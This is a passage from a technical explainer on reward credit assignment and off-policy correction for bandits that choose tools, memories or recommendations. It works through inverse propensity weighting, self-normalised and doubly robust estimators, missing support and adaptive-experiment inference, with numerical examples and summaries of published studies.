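The large penalty makes the bandit cautious. Suppose a stored fix has probability p of being right and earning 2, and otherwise does harm and earns −4. Its expected reward is 6p − 4. Abstaining is correct, and earns 0.5, only when the fix is wrong, so its expected reward is 0.5(1 − p). Ignoring the other terms, the bandit should use the fix only if p is above 0.69.

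Iscan replayed 40 stored events under each of two random seeds. RSCB-MC chose well 62.5% of the time and never used memory harmfully. Removing the three actions that avoid memory raised harmful use to 17.5% of cases and lowered total reward from −31.7 to −87.8. But in a separate test of 56 cases, the bandit never used memory, which was the wrong choice in 42.9% of them. The labels came from stored data, with no language model running, so these results show how the rule behaves but not how much it would help a working agent.

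When RSCB-MC declines to use a memory, it still records a reward for declining, whereas the update guard skips learning. To give the 0.5 reward for a correct abstention, the system has to know that the unused memory would have been wrong, which bandit feedback doesn't reveal. Iscan's stored labels supply this information. In a live assistant, someone would have to judge whether the memory would have been wrong, and for a greeting that is the same judgement the guard makes before the choice.

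### Giving the choice its own credit

With either the guard or the extra arms, the reward still depends on finished work. Even when every turn is a task, that may be too broad a measure of the bandit's choice, because so much else happens between the choice and the outcome.

*Thompson Sampling for Agent Learning* (2026), another post on Bob's blog, describes a bandit whose arms are short lessons for a coding agent, such as "always use absolute paths". The agent works in sessions and reads the lessons that match its current work. If a session produces something useful, every lesson the agent read gets one success; otherwise, each gets one failure. Lessons therefore get failures when the agent had nothing useful to do, and they get successes in productive sessions even if they played no part in the result.

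The dilution formula shows how weak this signal can be. Suppose 85% of sessions are productive anyway, and a lesson matters in one session out of ten, where it raises the chance of success to 95%. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.85, its recorded rate is 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a useless lesson. The agent would need about 10,000 sessions with each lesson for that difference to equal two standard errors. The post reports no results yet, only an expectation that the estimates will converge over 20 or more sessions. *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management*, which describes the system after more than 3,800 sessions, reports 97 active arms and automatic archiving of lessons that consistently underperform. With such a small signal, some of the archived lessons could have scored poorly by chance. Both posts are self-reported accounts of one project, and neither includes a comparison group.

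Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, measured a similar problem in a language model trained with reinforcement learning to choose skills. The model makes the choice as part of the text it writes, so there is no separate bandit. For each task, it receives the names and one-line descriptions of 16 skills. One is correct, five are misleading, and the other ten are ordinary skills from a public library. The model may open any number of them before and during the task.

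In the standard method, the model attempts each task several times. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below. Li and colleagues examined 12,800 attempts from such a training run. The words naming the chosen skill typically carried only 0.14% of an attempt's weight in training. In nearly 40% of the attempts that opened the correct skill, the later work went worse than average, so training made the right choice less likely. The choice still mattered, since the success rate on the same tasks was 11.2 points higher when the model opened the correct skill.

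SkillGate gives the choice of skill a separate reward. A decision to open a skill scores 1 if the skill is correct and the model opens no other, and 0 otherwise. Training then subtracts the average score of all such decisions in the group. Suppose five of eight attempts open only the correct skill and three open only a wrong one. The average is 0.625, so the right choices get +0.375 and the wrong ones get −0.625. Whether an attempt later succeeds affects only the reward for the rest of the model's output.

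On five benchmarks, success rose from 40.8% before this training to 53.2% with SkillGate, compared with 47.0% for the same amount of training on outcomes alone. The share of trials in which the model opened a misleading skill was 21.8% with SkillGate and 69.6% with outcomes alone. On a subset of the trials, Li and colleagues also tested where the credit has to go:

| Where the extra credit for selection goes | Success rate |
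|---|---|
| Nowhere (outcomes only) | 42.1% |
| To the whole attempt | 41.8% |
| To the first opening of the correct skill | 45.0% |
| To the only opening, if it is correct (SkillGate) | 50.0% |

Spreading the credit over the whole attempt, much as the lesson selector spreads it over a session, was no better than giving no credit. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

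A tool-list bandit could borrow the idea by recording whether the list contained the tool the task needed, instead of whether the task succeeded. This requires knowing which tool that was, just as SkillGate needs training tasks with a known correct skill. The method also can't fully replace the guard. When a user just says "thanks", no skill is correct, so every decision to open one scores 0. The average is then also 0, so training penalises none of these decisions, and an attempt that rightly opens nothing contains no decision to reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't give credit for abstaining, so a model would have to learn to abstain some other way.

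## How does off-policy correction repair biased records?

Even if every recorded reward is informative, a list can look good because the policy used it mostly for easy tasks. Suppose the assistant has two tool lists, A and B, and gets 1,000 visits, 500 from each of two types of user. Type 1 users ask for easier things. The policy uses A on 90% of their visits, but on only 10% of visits by type 2 users:

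| | Visits with A | Successes with A | Visits with B | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 450 | 270 (60%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Type 2 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| Total | 500 | 275 (55%) | 500 | 125 (25%) |

B is better on both types of task by ten percentage points, yet A's overall average is more than twice B's. Collecting more visits under the same policy wouldn't change this, because the policy would keep giving A the easy tasks.

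Off-policy correction uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. Here the operator wants to know how often the assistant would succeed if it always used B, or always used A.

### Weighting by the propensity

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) divides each reward by the probability that the policy would choose that arm for that user. The policy used B on one in ten type 1 visits, so each of those visits stands for ten. The 35 successes count as 350. B's 90 successes with type 2 users had a propensity of 0.9, so they count as 100. The estimates are

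B: (35/0.1 + 90/0.9) / 1,000 = 0.45
A: (270/0.9 + 5/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.35.

These are the success rates that each list would have if the assistant used it for everyone.

For the general formula, let π₀ be the policy that collected the log and π the policy to evaluate. Each row gets the weight w_i = π(a_i | x_i) / π₀(a_i | x_i), and the estimate is

V̂_IPW = (1/n) Σ w_i r_i.

For "always use B", π is 1 for B and 0 for A, which gives the calculation above.

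The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes two steps. Let q(x, a) be the true mean reward of arm a in context x. In that context the log contains arm a with probability π₀(a | x), so the expected value of one term is

Σ_a π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · q(x, a) = Σ_a π(a | x) q(x, a).

The logging policy cancels, which leaves the expected reward under π. Averaging over contexts gives the true value of π, and the mean of n such terms has the same expectation. (The cancellation requires π₀ to be above zero wherever π is, and x to include everything that influenced both the choice and the reward.)

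### What the correction costs

The corrected estimate for B depends heavily on the 50 type 1 visits with B. One extra success among them raises it by 0.01, nine times as much as an extra success with a type 2 user. For rewards of 0 or 1, the variance of a single term is

½ (0.7/0.1) + ½ (0.2/0.9) − 0.45² = 3.41.

Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.058. If the assistant had used B on all 1,000 visits, the standard error would have been √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000), or about 0.016. The log therefore gives an estimate for B about as precise as one from a direct test on 73 visits.

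The corrected estimates can also rank the lists in the wrong order. The true difference between the lists is 0.10, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.067, so A would have the higher estimate in roughly 7% of logs like this one.

### Reducing the noise

Part of the noise comes from how often each type of user happens to get B. Suppose B goes to 60 type 1 users instead of 50, and 42 of them succeed. The success rate is still 70%, but the IPW count of successes rises from 350 to 420, which raises the estimate from 0.45 to 0.52.

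Self-normalised weighting, often called SNIPS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

V̂_SN = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i.

In the example the weights now add up to 1,100, so the estimate is 520/1,100, or 0.47. The standard error over many logs falls from 0.058 to 0.039. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, also emphasise that the estimate can't leave the range of the observed rewards, as an ordinary IPW estimate can. For example, if the assistant has had only ten visits and two were type 1 successes with B, IPW estimates a success rate of at least 200%. Self-normalising introduces a small bias because the denominator is now random, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

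An additive baseline can do better still. It subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σ w_i (r_i − β).

This is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, because the weights average 1. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that, in large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the policy's true value. The best choice is usually different, β* = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w). For B, β* is 0.69, close to the success rate of type 1 users, whose visits cause most of the noise. Using it lowers the standard error to 0.035.

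Jeunen and Gupta's proof assumes a fixed logging policy and bounded weights. In practice, an analyst has to estimate β* from the log, which brings back a small bias unless the estimate uses separate rows. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small samples.

Clipping replaces each weight with min(w_i, c) for some cap c. With a cap of 5, the standard error for B drops to 0.030, but each type 1 visit with B now counts as five visits instead of ten. The expected estimates become 0.275 for B and 0.325 for A, so A looks better again. In this example, the cap has to be above 6.7 for B to have the higher expected estimate. Clipping distorts the estimates most where the old policy explored least, because those rows have the largest weights. It makes more sense when a few weights are in the thousands and a single lucky row could otherwise decide the result.

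### Predicting the missing rewards

The direct method uses no weights. It fits a model q̂(x, a) of the reward and averages the model's predictions for the arms that π would choose:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a | x_i) q̂(x_i, a).

A model with a separate success rate for each user type and list predicts 0.7 and 0.2 for the two types on list B, which gives the correct average of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.035. A model that ignores user type predicts 0.25 for everyone, the same as the raw average, and more data would reduce the standard error of that estimate without correcting its bias.

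The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and adds a weighted correction for their errors:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_a π(a | x_i) q̂(x_i, a) + w_i (r_i − q̂(x_i, a_i)) ].

Suppose the model predicts 0.25 for B for both types of user. This is too low by 0.45 for type 1 users and too high by 0.05 for type 2 users. With correct weights, the average correction is (0.45 − 0.05)/2 = 0.20, which brings the estimate to 0.45.

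Suppose the model is right, but the operator wrongly believes that B had a propensity of 0.5 for everyone. IPW would return 0.25. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.45, because the model's errors average zero for each type, whatever the weights. If the model ignores type and the operator also uses 0.5, the doubly robust estimate is 0.25 too.

A good model also reduces the noise. Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, note that with a correctly specified reward model, the estimator's mean squared error reaches the theoretical lower bound in large samples. But a flexible model can fit the log so closely that it leaves no errors to correct. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes that sample splitting, which means fitting the model on some rows and applying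 it to others, reduces this problem.

For logs of 1,000 visits, the large-sample formulas give these results for B, whose true value is 0.45:

| Estimator | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average, or direct method ignoring type | 0.25 | 0.019 |
| IPW | 0.45 | 0.058 |
| IPW with weights capped at 5 | 0.275 | 0.030 |
| Self-normalised | about 0.45 | 0.039 |
| Additive baseline, β = 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.035 |
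| Direct method with a rate for each type | 0.45 | 0.035 |
| Doubly robust, model ignoring type | 0.45 | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, model with a rate for each type | 0.45 | 0.035 |

The raw average has the smallest standard error of all, so a narrow interval is no evidence that an estimate is right.

### How the estimators compare in tests

No estimator is best in every setting. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) finds that the direct method does better with small samples and a new policy very unlike the old one, while unbiased estimators do better as the log grows and the policies become more alike. It also combines three estimators, weighting them to minimise the combined estimate's variance. On a single campaign from the Open Bandit Dataset, a public log of recommendations, the combined confidence interval was 47% as wide as the doubly robust one, and the combined estimate was closest to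 the true value.

In the simulations in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), the best additive baseline had lower error than both self-normalising and the doubly robust estimator. This could depend on the reward model, since in the table above the doubly robust estimator is noisier than the baseline with a poor model and about as noisy with a good one.

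Propensities are often estimates too. Spear and colleagues tested a version of self-normalising that compares each row's weight with the weights of rows with similar contexts, instead of with the whole log. They turned ten classification datasets into bandit problems, where each arm is a label and the reward is 1 if the label is correct. In most cases their version beat ordinary self-normalising when the propensities were estimated, and matched it when they were known. With continuous rewards it did worse.

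A method that measures each of two algorithms more accurately can still be worse at picking the better one. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) compares IPW on a log from algorithm A with an ordinary A/B test, which gives each algorithm its own random group of users and compares the averages. In one setting with 10,000 trials, the A/B test measured each algorithm more precisely, but it picked the worse algorithm 27.49% of the time, compared with 9.05% for IPW.

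The explanation is in the variance of a difference:

Var(V̂_A − V̂_B) = Var(V̂_A) + Var(V̂_B) − 2 Cov(V̂_A, V̂_B).

An A/B test evaluates two algorithms on separate groups of users, so the errors in the two estimates are independent and their covariance is zero. When two similar algorithms are evaluated on the same log, an unusually good batch of users raises both estimates, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Konishi and colleagues bring this advantage into A/B tests by comparing each algorithm with a hypothetical one halfway between them. On real video-recommendation logs, their method needed half as much data for the same error rate. The advantage depends on the algorithms making similar choices. If one always chooses A and the other always chooses B, each row of the log counts toward only one estimate, and no error cancels.

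### Evaluating a policy and learning one

Evaluation estimates the value of one fixed policy, while learning searches for a good one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls evaluation the strictly easier task, because the log has to cover only what that one policy would do. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, suggest that learning is easier, because a learner needs only a direction in which the policy improves, while an evaluator has to estimate the value of a policy that may have moved in any direction.

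These claims are about different difficulties. The operator needs only the sign of a gap to learn that B is better for type 1 users, but needs its size to forecast B's success rate. But a learner that compares thousands of policies is prone to the winner's curse, so the operator should evaluate the chosen policy on rows not used to choose it.

A learner that ignores propensities can also copy the old policy's habits. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, study REINFORCE, a training method that makes a logged choice more likely in proportion to its reward. Without correction, it converges to choosing each item with probability proportional to

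(reward of the item) × (old policy's probability of choosing it).

In one simulation, item i out of ten has a reward of i, and the old policy chose it with probability (11 − i)/55, so it favoured the worst items. Without correction, the learner chooses each item in proportion to its reward times the old policy's probability of choosing it, which gives the best item a probability of 10/220, or 4.5%, the same as the worst one. Multiplying each update by π/π₀, the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old policy's, removes the old policy's influence, and the learner converges to always choosing the best item.

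For type 1 users in the tool-list example, the uncorrected learner would choose A with probability 0.54/(0.54 + 0.07), or 89%, barely less than the old 90%. If the operator deploys that policy, collects a new log and trains again, the odds of B against A grow by a factor of 7/6 each time. Type 1 users start getting B more often than A only after fifteen rounds of retraining. If the system always uses the most probable list instead of drawing at random, it uses A for every type 1 user from the first round and never tries B on them again.

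A learner needs no correction when it trains only on fresh choices by its current policy, because π and π₀ are then the same and every weight is 1. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, train a system this way to decide which language model should answer each prompt. The system draws models at random during training, but after deployment it always picks the one with the highest estimated chance of being best. Weighting can't correct the deployed system's log, because every model it didn't pick had a propensity of zero.

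### How corrected estimates feed back into the loop

Correcting the log changes the next policy, which then collects the next log. Before switching policies, the operator can use the estimate of the new policy's value to decide whether to deploy it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes using evaluation this way, where a narrow confidence interval for the new policy's value that lies above the current policy's value suggests that deployment is safe.

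In the example, the old policy succeeded on 400 of 1,000 visits, so the expected gain from always using B is 0.05. With a good reward model, the doubly robust estimate of that gain has a standard error of 0.031, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.11. The interval includes zero, so the switch to B wouldn't pass. The operator could instead randomly assign B to a larger share of visits and collect another log.

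Suppose the assistant now uses B on 90% of visits by both types and A on the remaining 10%. After 1,000 more visits, the new log alone gives a standard error of 0.017 for B, down from 0.058, and 0.058 for A, up from 0.027. The operator can check later whether A has improved only because the assistant still uses it on some visits.

When the operator combines the two logs, each row needs the propensity that applied when the assistant made the choice. Applying the new policy's propensities to the old rows would give estimated success rates of 14% for B and 275% for A.

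### A deployed correction at YouTube

Chen and colleagues tested their correction on one of the systems that nominate videos for YouTube's recommendations. The system chose among millions of videos and trained continuously, with a lag of under 24 hours. The reward reflected user activity over the following 4 to 10 hours, and recommendations that users didn't click received zero reward.

"Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System" describes a video recommender for which propensities couldn't be logged, because several systems supplied the data and some had no randomness. Part of the network was trained to predict which video the mixture of old policies would choose, and that prediction was used as π₀. The correction kept only the weight for the current choice. An exact correction would also multiply in the weights of all later choices, and that product can grow quickly,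 since five weights of 2 multiply to 32.

The system showed users a page of videos, so it needed several good candidates and not just the best one. If it draws K times, an item with probability π appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. The "top-K" correction therefore multiplies each update by the derivative of this expression,

K (1 − π)^(K−1).

For K = 16, the multiplier is near 16 when π is close to 0, and it falls to 3.3 at π = 0.1 and 0.6 at π = 0.2. Once an item is likely to be on the page, training stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other items.

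The live experiments compared each change with the production system at that time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding training data from 5% of users with randomised recommendations | Watch time +0.07% |
| Standard off-policy correction | Videos viewed +0.53%, no significant change in watch time |
| Top-K correction instead of the standard one, K = 16 | Watch time +0.85%, videos viewed −0.16% |
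| Raising the cap on weights from e³ (about 20) to e⁵ (about 148) | Watch time −0.52% |

The standard correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos, which weakened the loop in which popular videos become more popular. Chen and colleagues take the rise in videos viewed as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more, but this is weak evidence because watch time didn't change. The result for capping the weights is clearer. Larger weights could make the learner overfit to a few logged choices that happened to do well, so accepting some bias worked better.

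The figures can't be summed to get a total effect, because each improvement became the baseline for the next experiment. They also don't show what happens when a corrected system learns mainly from its own data. Only a small share of users got the test version of the standard correction, and nearly all of that version's training data came from the uncorrected system.

Matveev and colleagues have since restored some of the later weights that the YouTube team left out. On a public dataset of music listening, keeping several weights led to higher estimated rewards per session than keeping one. They estimated the rewards with a doubly robust method, which relies on a model of how users respond, and did not run a live test.

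### Why logs from a learning bandit need more care

The propensities stayed fixed in the two-type example. A learning bandit changes them after every result, but IPW, unlike raw averages, remains unbiased if the operator records the propensity for each round, because each term still has the right expectation given the earlier rounds.

The usual confidence interval fails. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, illustrate this with two equally good arms. In the first half of the experiment, each arm gets half the rounds. In the second half, the arm with the higher average so far gets 90% of the rounds.

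With 1,000 rounds and rewards that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the IPW estimate for an arm that took the lead has a standard error of about 0.039, because its later propensities were 0.9. For an arm that fell behind, the standard error is about 0.077. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the error divided by the standard error follows a normal distribution. Here that ratio has a skewed distribution, because a lucky start leads to a small standard error and an unlucky start to a large one. More rounds don't remove the skew, since early luck still determines the later propensities.

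Hadad and colleagues begin with a doubly robust score for each round. For one arm without contexts it is

Γ_t = m̂_t + (1{a_t = a} / e_t)(r_t − m̂_t),

where e_t is the arm's propensity in round t and m̂_t is a prediction of its reward from earlier rounds. A score's variance is about σ²/e_t, so scores from rounds with low propensity are very noisy. Adaptive weighting averages the scores with weights h_t that shrink when the propensity does:

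Q̂ = Σ h_t Γ_t / Σ h_t, with h_t = √(e_t / T) in the simplest version.

Each round then adds a variance of h_t² σ²/e_t = σ²/T to the sum in the numerator, whatever the propensity was. Early luck no longer affects how much noise later rounds contribute, and the error divided by the standard error follows a normal curve in long runs. In the two-stage example, the standard errors also fall slightly, to 0.038 for an arm that took the lead and 0.062 for one that fell behind. The random denominator introduces a small bias that vanishes as the experiment gets longer.

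The method needs known propensities, which may approach zero no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1. Bandit algorithms with the lowest possible regret try bad arms less often than this, so getting valid intervals requires giving up some reward.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on three arms with a modified Thompson sampling rule that kept every propensity above t^(−0.7)/3. The adaptively weighted intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the worst arm got only around 50 of 100,000 rounds. Intervals around raw averages contained the true value far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly so. Unweighted doubly robust scores were unbiased but gave wide intervals and large errors. A second version of the weights, which discounts improbable choices more heavily, was more accurate than the simplest one.

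Raw averages often had the lower mean squared error, though, especially when the arms' mean rewards were far apart, so an operator who only wants a good estimate may prefer them. Hadad and colleagues also recommend confidence sequences, a different kind of interval around the raw average. These are wider, but they work with deterministic rules such as UCB1 and remain valid if the operator stops early, whereas the adaptively weighted interval is valid only at an end date fixed in advance.

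The choice of bandit algorithm therefore affects which remedy is available. Wang and colleagues describe UCB as "stable" because the number of times it pulls each arm settles near a predictable value, so its averages are closer to normally distributed. They describe Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy as unstable, but these algorithms randomize their choices, which gives them the positive propensities that weighting requires.

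Newer work extends adaptive weighting to policies that use contexts. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) estimates how much better a learned policy is than a fixed baseline. It trains a policy on the log up to each point and tests it on the next row, so it never tests a policy on data used to train it. It gives later rows less weight if the bandit was exploiting heavily. On synthetic data and data based on Jester, a collection of joke ratings, its confidence intervals usually had the intended coverage and were narrower than those of the other methods tested.

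Most of these methods still evaluate a policy that doesn't learn while it runs. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) points out that some standard estimators allow the logging policy to adapt, but none allows the evaluated policy to adapt. An operator can use these methods to estimate how list B or last week's frozen policy would have done. To estimate how Thompson sampling would have done in place of epsilon-greedy, the operator would need a method that also accounts for the different data Thompson sampling would have collected and learned from.

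## When does off-policy correction fail?

Weighting worked on the log with two user types because the old policy tried both lists with both types, the operator knew the propensities, and every reward measured success on a task. Real logs often fail to meet one of these conditions.

### Arms the old policy never used

Suppose the old policy gives type 1 users list A every time, while type 2 users still get B on 90% of visits. B would succeed on 70% of type 1 visits, but the log contains no such visits. The IPW estimate for always using B is now

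(0 + 90/0.9) / 1,000 = 0.10,

although the true value is still 0.45. The missing visits add nothing to the sum, which has the same effect as recording a failure for each of them. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula for this bias:

−E[ Σ π(a | x) q(x, a) ], summing over the arms with π₀(a | x) = 0.

Here it is −½ × 0.7 = −0.35. A longer log doesn't reduce it. Clipping doesn't either, because a few large weights aren't the cause.

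The error also depends on how the operator codes the rewards. Recording a success as 0 and a failure as −1 should make no difference, but the missing visits, which contribute 0, then count as successes. B's estimate becomes −0.40, which corresponds to a success rate of 60%. A's estimate corresponds to 35% under both codings, so B looks better than A under this coding but worse under the original one. Self-normalising removes this dependence, but it estimates B's success rate as 20%, which is the rate for type 2 users alone.

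Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for a learner that has to work with such a log:

- **Forbid the untried arms.** The new policy may use an arm only where the old one might have used it. It can then never discover that B is better for type 1 users.
- **Fill in the missing rewards.** The learner assumes either the lowest possible reward or a model's prediction. The doubly robust estimator does the latter automatically.
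- **Limit the use of untried arms.** The new policy may put at most a share κ of its choices on them. The learner can estimate this share from the weights, because the expected average weight is 1 minus the share. For "always use B", the average weight is 0.5, so half of its choices have no data behind them.

In tests on image-classification and credit-card data, Sachdeva and colleagues found that the limit and the doubly robust method both worked well. Forbidding untried arms did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best arm. Removing input features from the reward model made the doubly robust method worse but didn't affect the limit, because the limit doesn't use a reward model. The researchers recommend the limit for most practical uses. It controls the risk from missing data, but the operator still doesn't learn how B would do with type 1 users.

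To learn that, the assistant has to try B on them. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, limit exploration to the arms that the log doesn't cover and use the log for the rest. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) points out that an operator can prevent the problem in future logs just by keeping every arm's probability above a small floor. But a very low floor gives noisy estimates. If type 1 users got B on 2% of visits instead of the original 10%, the standard error for B over 1,000 visits would be 0.13 instead of 0.058.

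An operator has no data on a new arm, but others may have already used it. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) uses logs from other "domains", such as other hospitals or countries. Its method groups domains with similar average rewards and splits an arm's expected reward into a part shared by the group and a part specific to each domain. It estimates the shared part by weighting the group's pooled logs and the specific part with a reward model. This requires only that the arm appear in the logs of at least one domain in the group. The estimate is unbiased if the reward model is wrong by the same amount in every domain of the group. The operator can't check this condition for a new arm, because its own log has no data on that arm.

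### Rules that leave nothing to chance

In each round, UCB1 gives one arm a propensity of 1 and every other arm 0. If it used list B in 1,000 of 10,000 rounds and B succeeded 600 times, the IPW estimate for always using B is 600/10,000, or 0.06. Self-normalising gives 0.6, but this is B's raw average, which adaptive sampling biases. Wang and colleagues worked out the size of that bias for UCB-type rules, and therefore suggest correcting the average with their formula instead of weighting.

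If a fixed rule chooses by context, cases near its cutoff can still be informative. Suppose the assistant scores each message for difficulty from 0 to 1, and uses list A below 0.5 and list B above. Messages that score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, so the difference in their success rates mostly reflects the lists. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds an estimator on such cases. The estimator discards most of the log. Applying its result to a message that scores 0.9 also requires an assumption about how the difference in success rates between the lists changes with difficulty, the simplest being that it stays the same.

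When a site shows a fixed ranking, the users may supply the missing randomness. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, weight each item by the probability that the user clicks on it:

probability of a click under the new policy / probability of a click under the old one.

In their example, the old policy always shows three items in the same order. The other five possible orders never occur, so ordinary weighting has no data on them. But users still click on the third item with probability 0.2. The new policy often moves that item up, which raises the click probability to 0.48, so what the user does after clicking on it gets a weight of 0.48/0.2 = 2.4.

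The method assumes that what happens after a click, such as a purchase, doesn't depend on the other items in the ranking. It also requires the click probabilities. If the third item's click probability under the new policy is estimated at 0.36 when it is really 0.48, its weight falls to 1.8 and its contribution is a quarter too low. Since these users have only ever seen the item in third place, its click rate in first place has to come from a model of how people read lists. The method therefore involves guessing clicks instead of rewards, which is often easier because sites record so many clicks.

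### Propensities that are wrong or missing

Suppose the bandit draws list C for 10% of messages, but a later check on prompt length replaces it with another list half the time. C's true propensity is 0.05, while the log says 0.10. In 10,000 messages, C appears 500 times and succeeds 300 times. The correct estimate is

(300/0.05) / 10,000 = 0.60,

but the log gives

(300/0.10) / 10,000 = 0.30.

The error halves C's weighted total. If the log had 0.025 instead, the total would double, and the estimated success rate would be an impossible 120%.

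Self-normalising corrects this mistake, because every weight for C is wrong by the same factor and the factor cancels. It helps less when the error varies with the context. In the original two-type log, suppose the operator records B's propensity for type 1 users as 0.2 instead of 0.1 but records the correct propensity for type 2 users. IPW then gives 0.275 for B and self-normalising gives 0.37, both below the true 0.45.

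The best remedy is to log the probability of the list that the model receives after every filter and fallback. If these probabilities weren't logged, an analyst can estimate them by training a model to predict the old policy's choices. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) uses logistic regression for this and describes the trade-off between the noise caused by very small estimated propensities and the bias caused by raising them to a minimum value. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) uses the estimated propensities in a doubly robust estimator, so a correct reward model can make up for errors in them.

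An estimated propensity can also hide a lack of overlap. Logistic regression never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so it assigns a small positive propensity even to a list that the assistant could never have used. The propensity table then looks complete, although the log has no rows with that list.

### Too many arms, or whole lists of them

If a bandit chooses uniformly among 1,000 tools, a log of 10,000 messages has about ten rows for each tool, and each row has a weight of 1,000. The problem is far worse for lists. There are 1,860,480 possible ordered pages of five videos chosen from 20, so a log of a million random pages will probably not contain the one the operator wants to evaluate.

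Assumptions about users can reduce the weights. Tanaka and colleagues review the common ones. For a random log and one fixed new page, they lead to these weights:

| Assumption about users | Weight on a matching row |
|---|---|
| None | 1,860,480 |
| Users read from the top, and lower items don't affect higher ones | 20 for the first video, 380 for the second, up to 1,860,480 for the fifth |
| Each video's reward depends only on the video and its place | 20 for every video |

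The last assumption makes the problem manageable, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose two videos are nearly identical, and users watch each one 30% of the time when it appears without the other. An estimator that treats them as independent predicts 0.6 views for a page with both. If everyone who watches one skips the other, the true figure may be little more than 0.3.

For single arms, the usual approach is to group similar arms. With 1,000 tools in 20 equal groups, weighting by group reduces the weights from 1,000 to 20. But if a group's tools succeed 50% of the time on average and the new policy picks one that succeeds 70% of the time, the weighted estimate is 50% unless a reward model supplies the difference. Natsubori and colleagues cite several methods that rely on such structure and caution that this structure is "not always learnable".

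An operator who plans ahead may not need these assumptions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues that the old policy's probabilities strongly affect the error in any finite log, so the operator should choose them to suit the later evaluation. For example, randomising among ten candidate pages gives weights of 10 with no assumptions about how people read, but the log is useful only for comparing those ten pages.

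### When a hidden cause affects the reward

If the original two-type log lacks the user's type, weighting still works as long as the system recorded the propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it made each choice. If the analyst has to estimate the propensities from the remaining columns, each list appears to have a propensity of 0.5. The weighted estimates are then 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B, the same as the raw averages. This can also happen when an employee overrides the bandit for reasons that nobody records. Those reasons affect both the choice and the outcome, and weights based on the recorded context can't remove the resulting bias.

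A bandit can also go wrong when it bases its choices only on recorded context. *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2021) studies a news site that knows its readers' ages but not how much free time they have. Free time is related to age and makes people read more, whatever the site recommends. A learner that estimates how age affects the appeal of sports articles will therefore partly measure the effect of free time.

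In their simplest example, a standard article has a known reward c, and a sports article has an expected reward of αv, where v is the reader's age on a scale from 0 to 1. Free time and other unrecorded factors add a term ε to the reward. The learner doesn't know α, so it goes through a cycle:

1. It has an estimate α̂ and recommends sports when α̂v is above c, which means to readers with v above c/α̂.
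2. It sees how the sports article does with those readers only.
3. It fits a straight line to these results. The slope combines the true effect of age with the relation between age and free time among these readers.
4. The slope becomes the new estimate. This moves the age cutoff and changes which readers appear in the next data.

The process can settle only where the data that an estimate produces lead back to the same estimate:

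α̂ = α + Cov(v, ε | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂).

Li and colleagues call the difference between α̂ and α the self-fulfilling bias. In their numerical example, c is 1, α is 15 and ages are spread evenly. For their choice of ε, the equation becomes

α̂ = 17 − 80/α̂ + 100/α̂²,

which has the solutions 2, 5 and 10. The true value of 15 is not among them. If the estimate is 4, the new data have a slope of 3.25, so the estimate falls. If it is 6, they have a slope of 6.44, so it rises. In 500 simulated runs of a greedy learner, most estimates ended up at either 2 or 10.

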